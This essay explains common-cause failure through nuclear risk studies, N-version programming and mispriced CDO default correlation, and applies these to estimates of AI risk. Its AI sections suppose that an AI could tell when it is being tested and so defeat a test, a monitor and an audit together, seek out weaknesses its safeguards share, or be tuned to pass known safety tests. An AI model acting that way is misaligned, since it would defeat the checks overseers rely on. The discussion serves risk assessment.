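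Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's overall estimate of the risk of a meltdown was too high or too low. They thought it understated the risk by handling common causes badly, but overstated it by giving operators too little credit for improvising and by using cautious regulatory assumptions. They were sure only that the stated range of uncertainty was much too narrow. The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented the low probabilities with too much confidence. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too small.

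### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

On March 22, 1975, seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The plant's design required the cables of backup systems to run separately, so that one fire couldn't destroy them all, but the builders had broken that rule in places.

Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and operators lost the other four after five and a half hours. Only a small pump meant for another purpose was then still supplying water to the core. Workers restored the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

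Rasmussen's team later estimated the probability that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the core was hotter. They assumed the failure time was random, with an average of five and a half hours, and got 63%. Lewis and colleagues objected that the timing wasn't random, because the four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank that had run out. They pointed out that, by the team's reasoning, a car that gets 250 miles from one tank of fuel would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting 500 from the next.

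They advised starting from the events that could disable many systems at once: fires, earthquakes, attacks, explosions, large electrical failures, human error, floods and tsunamis, and violent storms. This approach also catches accidents that the trees leave out. Rasmussen's team had studied only the accident sequences that looked reasonably likely on an ordinary analysis, but a common cause can make a discarded sequence likely.

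One of the listed events caused the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Only one emergency generator could still supply power, because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and its electrical equipment stayed dry. It kept reactors 5 and 6 safe. Two other air-cooled generators survived the flood, but the water had ruined the switchgear that carried their power. More generators in the flooded basements would hardly have helped.

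### The beta-factor model

The simplest standard method for common causes is the *beta-factor model*, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It works like this for two identical pumps:

1. Estimate the chance that one pump fails when it is needed. Call this Q, and suppose it is 0.001.
2. Estimate what share of those failures come from causes that would disable both pumps. This share is beta (β), and suppose it is 0.1.
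3. Split Q into a shared part, βQ = 0.0001, and a separate part, (1 − β)Q = 0.0009.
4. Add the chance of a shared failure to the chance of two separate ones:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, while multiplying 0.001 by 0.001, as if the failures were independent, gives one in a million. The second term is so small that an engineer could leave it out.

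The model also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Design, with each pump failing once in 1,000 demands | How often all the pumps fail |
|---|---|
| Two pumps, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two pumps, beta of 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three pumps, beta of 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two pumps, beta of 2% | 1 in 48,000 |

A third pump adds almost no safety, because in this model whatever disables the first two also disables the third. Reducing beta to 2% makes the system nearly five times less likely to fail. Engineers might do this by buying the second pump from a different maker and putting it in another building.

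Beta is close to the conditional probability used in the chain rule. If one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 0.00010081/0.001, or about 10%. The naive product uses the marginal 0.1% instead.

#### Estimating beta from records

Suppose a set of power plants has recorded 90 occasions on which one pump of a pair failed and 5 on which both failed for the same reason. That makes 100 pump failures, of which 10 were part of joint failures, so beta is 10%. The estimate is rough because joint failures are rare. With two joint failures instead of five, beta would have been 4 out of 94, or about 4%.

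Later models allow a shared cause to disable some copies and spare others. The *multiple Greek letter* model uses a series of conditional probabilities. Beta is the chance that whatever disabled one copy also disabled at least one more, and gamma is the chance that, if it disabled two, it also disabled a third. If one pump fails once in 1,000 demands, beta is 10% and gamma is 50%, then three pumps all fail about once in 20,000 demands (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5). Adding the third pump therefore halves the risk that every pump fails. In the beta-factor model, gamma is always 100%.

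The *alpha-factor* model counts failure events instead of failed parts. US nuclear risk assessments mostly use one of these two models, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. For groups of two components, *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives a general estimate that about 2% of failure events disable both. This is equivalent to a beta of about 4%, because out of 100 events, 98 would disable one component and 2 would disable both, so 4 of the 102 component failures would be joint.

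Beta varies widely by cause. When the cause is extreme environmental stress, such as storm debris blocking the water intake, about 22% of events disable both components, a beta of 36%. Wishart and colleagues therefore suggest taking these cases out of the average and modeling them as consequences of the storm. Making "alignment is hard" a premise applies the same remedy to an AI risk argument. An analyst who uses the 4% average every day will overestimate joint failures in calm weather and badly underestimate them in a storm.

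The data are thin even in this industry. The NRC's database contains 434 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, and analysts have to divide them by type of component, type of failure and cause. About a quarter of the resulting cause-specific estimates are so uncertain that Wishart and colleagues would drop them from future datasets. Assigning causes is also difficult, because the database allows only one per failure. In one example, a steam leak made a pump's room humid, and the pump failed because the humidity reached its controls through a cabinet that maintenance workers hadn't sealed properly.

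Analysts who lack data have often treated component failures as either fully independent or fully dependent. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026) note in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* that earthquake studies of nuclear plants have long relied on simplifications such as this.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tried to get the benefits of backups with *N-version programming*. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The idea came from hardware, where identical parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it isn't obvious the gain carries over to software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using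 pairs of programs for the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and for Swedish railway signals.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

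Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. With independent failures, the chance of even one such case would have been less than one in a trillion.

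A program's marginal probability of failure can be very misleading when another program has failed. A program from California failed on 936 of the million cases, or 0.09%. One from Virginia failed on 323, and the Californian program failed on all of those too. Knowing that the Virginian program had failed on a case therefore raised the Californian program's chance of failing on it from 0.09% to 100%.

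The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

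Knight and Leveson warn against reading too much into one experiment with short programs, and they don't conclude that N-version programming is useless. It may be worth using even if it is less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misdescribing their work.

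The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them easily. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes than when 27 students each wrote one.

### Why separate programmers fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. Two programmers who work separately are independent *on that input*, so they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the result is:

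P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the naive product. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This has the same structure as the hard-or-easy alignment example, with inputs in place of possible worlds.

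Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written with deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulties, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance between their failure probabilities is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

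Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs. With either method, ten of them are hard, and a program has a 50% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. Every program then fails 0.5% of the time, and if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0025% of the time.

| The two programs | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Same method, so the same ten inputs are hard for both | 0.25% |
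| Different methods, with five hard inputs in common | 0.125% |
| Different methods, with no hard inputs in common | 0% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Changing the method halves the joint failures, but they are still 50 times as common as the naive product implies. The kind of difference also matters. People at two universities on opposite sides of the country made the same mistakes, because distance doesn't change which parts of a geometry problem are hard.

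### Applying this to AI risk

These methods apply most directly to the parts of an AI risk argument in which several safeguards must all fail. Before multiplying the failure probabilities, a forecaster can ask what each safeguard relies on, as Lewis and colleagues recommended. For instance, a pre-release test, an automated monitor and an outside audit could all fail if the AI can tell when it is being tested, just as the four valves failed when their shared air tank ran out.

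As with the alignment techniques, shared causes set a minimum for the joint probability, which the beta-factor model can estimate. If each of these three safeguards misses a dangerous system 1% of the time, multiplying the probabilities as if the misses were independent gives one in a million. But if 5% of the misses have a cause that defeats all three safeguards, the correct figure is about one in 2,000. Even if only one miss in 10,000 had such a cause, the true probability would be about two in a million. Anyone who claims one in a million therefore needs evidence that shared causes are almost nonexistent. Correct conditional probabilities already include this minimum.

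A forecaster can't use nuclear power's value of beta for AI. The 4% average comes largely from pumps, valves and generators, which often fail because a single part wears out, whereas mistakes in AI training are more like mistakes in a program. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about 20% of the individual failures happened on cases where at least one other program also failed. If the programs had failed independently, the share would have been roughly 1%. For two copies of the same AI model, one checking the other, the share could be much higher than 20%.

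As with the pumps, diverse safeguards help more than extra copies of the same one, but only if they fail in different situations. A second AI monitor may miss the same things as the first, because models often share errors. Limiting the system's permissions adds more diversity, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing bad behavior.

#### Risk assessment without failure records

Several groups have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses broad bands of likelihood, such as orders of magnitude, because no records would support precise figures. Its workbook includes instructions to consider dependencies between steps. Shared causes matter just as much when the bands are broad, because overlooking them in the example of the three safeguards changes the answer by nearly three orders of magnitude.

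The cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues condition on how capable the AI is, which resembles the proposal to model storms separately from ordinary pump failures. This approach works best for causes that people have already identified.

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by testing it a thousand times, replacing it when it breaks, and comparing it with similar pumps elsewhere. Nobody can do this for the disempowerment of humanity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that current AI systems don't divide into components with known failure rates, and that a system may find ways to fail that its designers never considered. A flood hits a basement that holds all the generators only by chance, but a capable AI with the wrong goals might look for a weakness that its safeguards share. Beta could then be much higher when the system is trying to defeat its safeguards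 than in any test where it wasn't trying.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, even for ordinary software, no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. If two programs are supposed to fail together only once in a billion hours, testing one pair until the first joint failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

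Engineers also use personal judgment where they lack data, and Lewis and colleagues defended this. They compared it to betting on horses, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over many races. But the people who set those odds have watched a great many races. The committee thought that judgment could go seriously wrong where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. There is also no experience of the last steps of an AI risk chain. Researchers can get experience of some of the earlier steps by planting dangerous behavior in a test system, running several monitors on it and counting how often they all miss it.

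## What did the mispricing of default correlation show?

Banks and credit rating agencies had far more data on failed loans than anyone has on failed AI safeguards, and still badly misjudged how often loans would fail together. Their mistakes contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–08. They used a formula that accounted for a shared cause instead of assuming that loans failed independently, but they had little evidence for some of the numbers they put into it.

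### How tranches work

A bank can pool many loans and sell investors the right to the repayments. It divides these rights into *tranches*, layers that take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first and pays the most interest. The senior tranche loses money only after the junior tranche has lost everything.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with a pool of two loans. Each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both borrowers repay, while the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. The senior tranche fails 1% of the time if the defaults are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, which makes it no safer than a single loan.

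Suppose three independent loans, each with a 10% chance of default, back three tranches. The senior tranche fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two of the three tranches are safer than the loans behind them. Banks sold securities of this kind as *collateralized debt obligations*, or CDOs.

Many institutions are allowed to buy only debt that a rating agency, such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch, considers safe. The grades run down from AAA through AA, A and BBB, and anything rated BB or lower is called "junk". About 60% of the world's pooled securities had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

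### Li's formula

To rate a senior tranche, an agency needs the joint probability of default. Insurers had faced a similar problem with married couples. They usually assumed that spouses' deaths were independent, although losing a spouse raises a person's own risk of dying. Actuaries modeled this dependence with a copula, which joins separate distributions into one. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how David Li, who had taught actuarial science, applied the same method to companies by treating a default like a death.

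In *On Default Correlation*, Li (2000) rejects the assumption that defaults are independent, because companies default more often in recessions. The *Gaussian copula* gives each borrower a hidden score drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Borrowers' scores are correlated, and a borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold.

Banks later adopted a simpler *one-factor* version because it ran faster on their computers. It splits borrower i's score into two parts:

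Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ.

Let Φ(x) be the share of the bell curve below x, and let Φ⁻¹ reverse that calculation. For a 10% chance of default, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(10%), or −1.28. If we know that the economy is in state m, each borrower's chance of default is:

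p(m) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ)]

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and each loan has a 10% chance of default overall. That chance is only 3.5% when the economy is in its average state, but 21% when the economy is one standard deviation worse and 57% when it is two standard deviations worse. Given the state of the economy, the borrowers are independent, so both default with probability p(m)². Averaging this over all states gives the joint probability:

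| Correlation between scores (ρ) | Chance that both loans default | Chance that one defaults if the other has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

This is the hard-or-easy alignment example with a continuous variable instead of two cases. A bad economy makes every default more likely, just as hard alignment makes every premise more likely. The naive product is too low by the covariance between the defaults, which is 2.2 percentage points when ρ is 0.5.

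### Why the formula underestimates joint extremes

The Gaussian copula makes failures look less connected as they become rarer. With ρ still at 0.5:

| Chance that each loan defaults | Both, if independent | Both, with the copula | Chance that one defaults if the other has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0054% | 5% |

If one borrower has a very low score, the formula implies that the other's score will be only half as low on average. The second borrower needs additional bad luck to reach the same threshold, and the lower the threshold, the more it needs. In the beta-factor model that engineers use, by contrast, the last column would stay roughly constant. A real disaster may be more likely to hit everything at once, as a flood in a basement ruins all the generators.

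Traders saw signs of this weakness. They could work backward from a tranche's price to the correlation that would justify it. All the tranches of a CDO depend on the same pool of loans, so their prices should all have implied the same correlation. But according to *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), the most senior tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. At times during the crisis, no correlation could explain its price. Prices also include a reward for bearing risk, so they don't directly measure how often loans fail together.

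Modelers then dropped the assumption that lenders would always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed. When they let that share fall in a bad economy, the model usually matched prices again. A shared cause can increase the loss from each failure as well as its probability.

### How small errors grow

Even a good formula gives poor answers if its inputs are wrong, and tranches magnify errors in the inputs. The middle tranche of the three-loan pool fails if at least two loans default. If each loan's true chance of default is 20% instead of 10%, the tranche fails 10.4% of the time instead of 2.8%.

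Banks also built new CDOs out of the tranches of old ones. Suppose one of these new securities fails only if the middle tranches of two separate pools both fail. If the loans default independently, each with a 10% probability, the security fails 0.08% of the time. Doubling the default probability to 20% raises that to 1.1%, about 14 times as high. If the two middle tranches always fail together because both pools depend on the same housing market, the security fails 2.8% of the time even with 10% loans, which is 36 times the original estimate.

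Coval and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. They combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. They then changed one input at a time:

| Input changed | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the new pool |
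|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA |
| Chance of default raised to 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Chance of default raised to 10% | A range | Too risky for any rating; expected payments fall by half |
| Correlation raised to 0.6 | BBB range | C; expected payments fall by a quarter |

The original senior tranches lost their top rating quite easily, but investors' expected payments barely changed, falling by only 0.01% when the chance of default doubled to 10%. The middle tranche of the new pool started with the same AAA rating but did far worse. The simulation also assumed that different pools were independent, which was optimistic for real mortgage pools.

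### Predicted and actual failures

AAA corporate bonds had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, according to Fitch's historical data. In 2007 the bank Merrill Lynch sold 30 AAA tranches of CDOs built from mortgage-backed and similar securities. By the following summer, 27 of them had junk ratings. On Fitch's scale, even the best junk bonds have a ten-year default rate of about 10%, more than 50 times the AAA figure.

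Those new ratings were revised forecasts rather than defaults. According to the consultancy Fideres, CDOs of this type that S&P rated AAA in 2006 defaulted at 5,000 times the predicted rate. At most 100% of them could default, so the predicted rate must have been 0.02% or lower. The ratio is so large partly because the prediction was so close to zero.

### The dispute over the cause

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blames Li's formula for helping to bring down the financial system. MacKenzie and Spears disagree. The largest losses came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities, and the rating agencies had only partly moved from older, simpler Gaussian models to Li's version. MacKenzie and Spears see the numbers the agencies put into these models as a much bigger problem.

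One of those numbers was the correlation between two companies' assets. Nobody could observe it directly, so banks used the correlation between the companies' share prices instead. S&P chose 0.3 for companies in the same industry. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reports that it did so partly to keep its new ratings consistent with its old ones. S&P then used the same 0.3 for mortgage securities, for which it had even less data. One team rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs built from them, so neither examined the whole structure.

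The other explanation is that the agencies underestimated how often individual borrowers would default. Records of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, went back only to the 1990s, when house prices were rising almost continuously. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a 2007 call in which Fitch admitted that its model would "break down completely" if house prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period.

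We can compare the two errors with a formula that the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived for very large pools of similar loans. The chance that more than a share x of the loans default is:

P(more than x default) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ]

Suppose the senior tranche loses money if more than 30% of the loans default:

| Chance that each loan defaults | Correlation between scores | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
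|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.9% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 45% |

A wrong correlation can make the estimate 14 times too low. But if each loan's true chance of default is 10%, no correlation can raise the senior tranche's risk above about 12%. If most of the senior tranches in a market like this fail, the default rates assumed for individual loans were probably wrong too.

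The two explanations overlap. A fall in house prices is a shared cause of default, so records that don't include one can lead an analyst to underestimate both the default rate and the correlation between defaults. In the earlier example, two loans each have a 10% chance of default and a score correlation of 0.5. Their default rate is 1% in the better half of economic conditions and 19% in the worse half. An analyst with records from only the better half would estimate a default rate of 1%. They would see both loans default only 0.02% of the time, and calculate a correlation between the defaults of about 0.01. Over all conditions, both loans default 3.2% of the time and the correlation is 0.25.

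*CDO (Mis)Pricing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) attributes part of the mispricing to poorly specified models as well as to a shortage of historical data. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* examines 916 CDOs and finds that their AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the rating agency's own model implied. The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later did worse, so following the model would have been safer in those cases.

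Incentives also helped keep the Gaussian copula in use. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight modelers before the crisis. Five gave an opinion of the model, and only the most junior came close to defending it. The others kept using it because their banks' accountants and risk managers did. A trader who used the standard model could record the expected profit from a ten-year deal immediately and receive a bonus for it that year.

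However, these modelers mostly worked with CDOs based on company debt, whose losses were large but didn't threaten to destroy their banks. The catastrophic losses came from mortgage CDOs, and many people who traded those did little modeling of their own. One senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which correlation model the firm used.

For the mortgage CDOs, the more important incentive was getting a high rating. Banks could download S&P's rating software and check a CDO's design before selling it. Two interviewees described using computer programs to search for the highest-paying pools that would still produce large AAA tranches. High interest usually means high risk, so such a search tends to select loans whose risk the rating model underestimates. Demand for these CDOs also displaced investors who had carefully checked the underlying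 mortgages. The low correlations in the rating models therefore helped create a market in which more bad loans failed together.

### What carries over to AI risk

The chance that everything fails at once depends heavily on what happens in rare, bad conditions, which people have observed least. Tests in which AI monitors rarely miss the same problem are like a record of defaults from good years. They are weak evidence of how the monitors would do against a system trying to defeat them.

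AI companies can also search for favorable results, as the designers of CDOs did. If a developer adjusts its system until it passes a known set of safety tests, the remaining dangers are likely to be ones that all the tests miss. Combining several audits that each combine several tests could then magnify the error, as building CDOs from other CDOs did.

Assuming independence causes larger proportional errors when events are rare, so the size of the errors in credit markets doesn't carry over to every AI risk estimate. With a score correlation of 0.5, two events that each have a 0.1% chance happen together 54 times as often as they would if they were independent. Two premises that each have a 50% chance are both true 33% of the time instead of 25%. Six such premises are all true 14% of the time instead of 1.6%, which is a serious error but much smaller than the error for six rare events. Credit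 markets are a closer match for a set of safeguards that each rarely fail than for a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, whose probabilities run from 40% to 95%.
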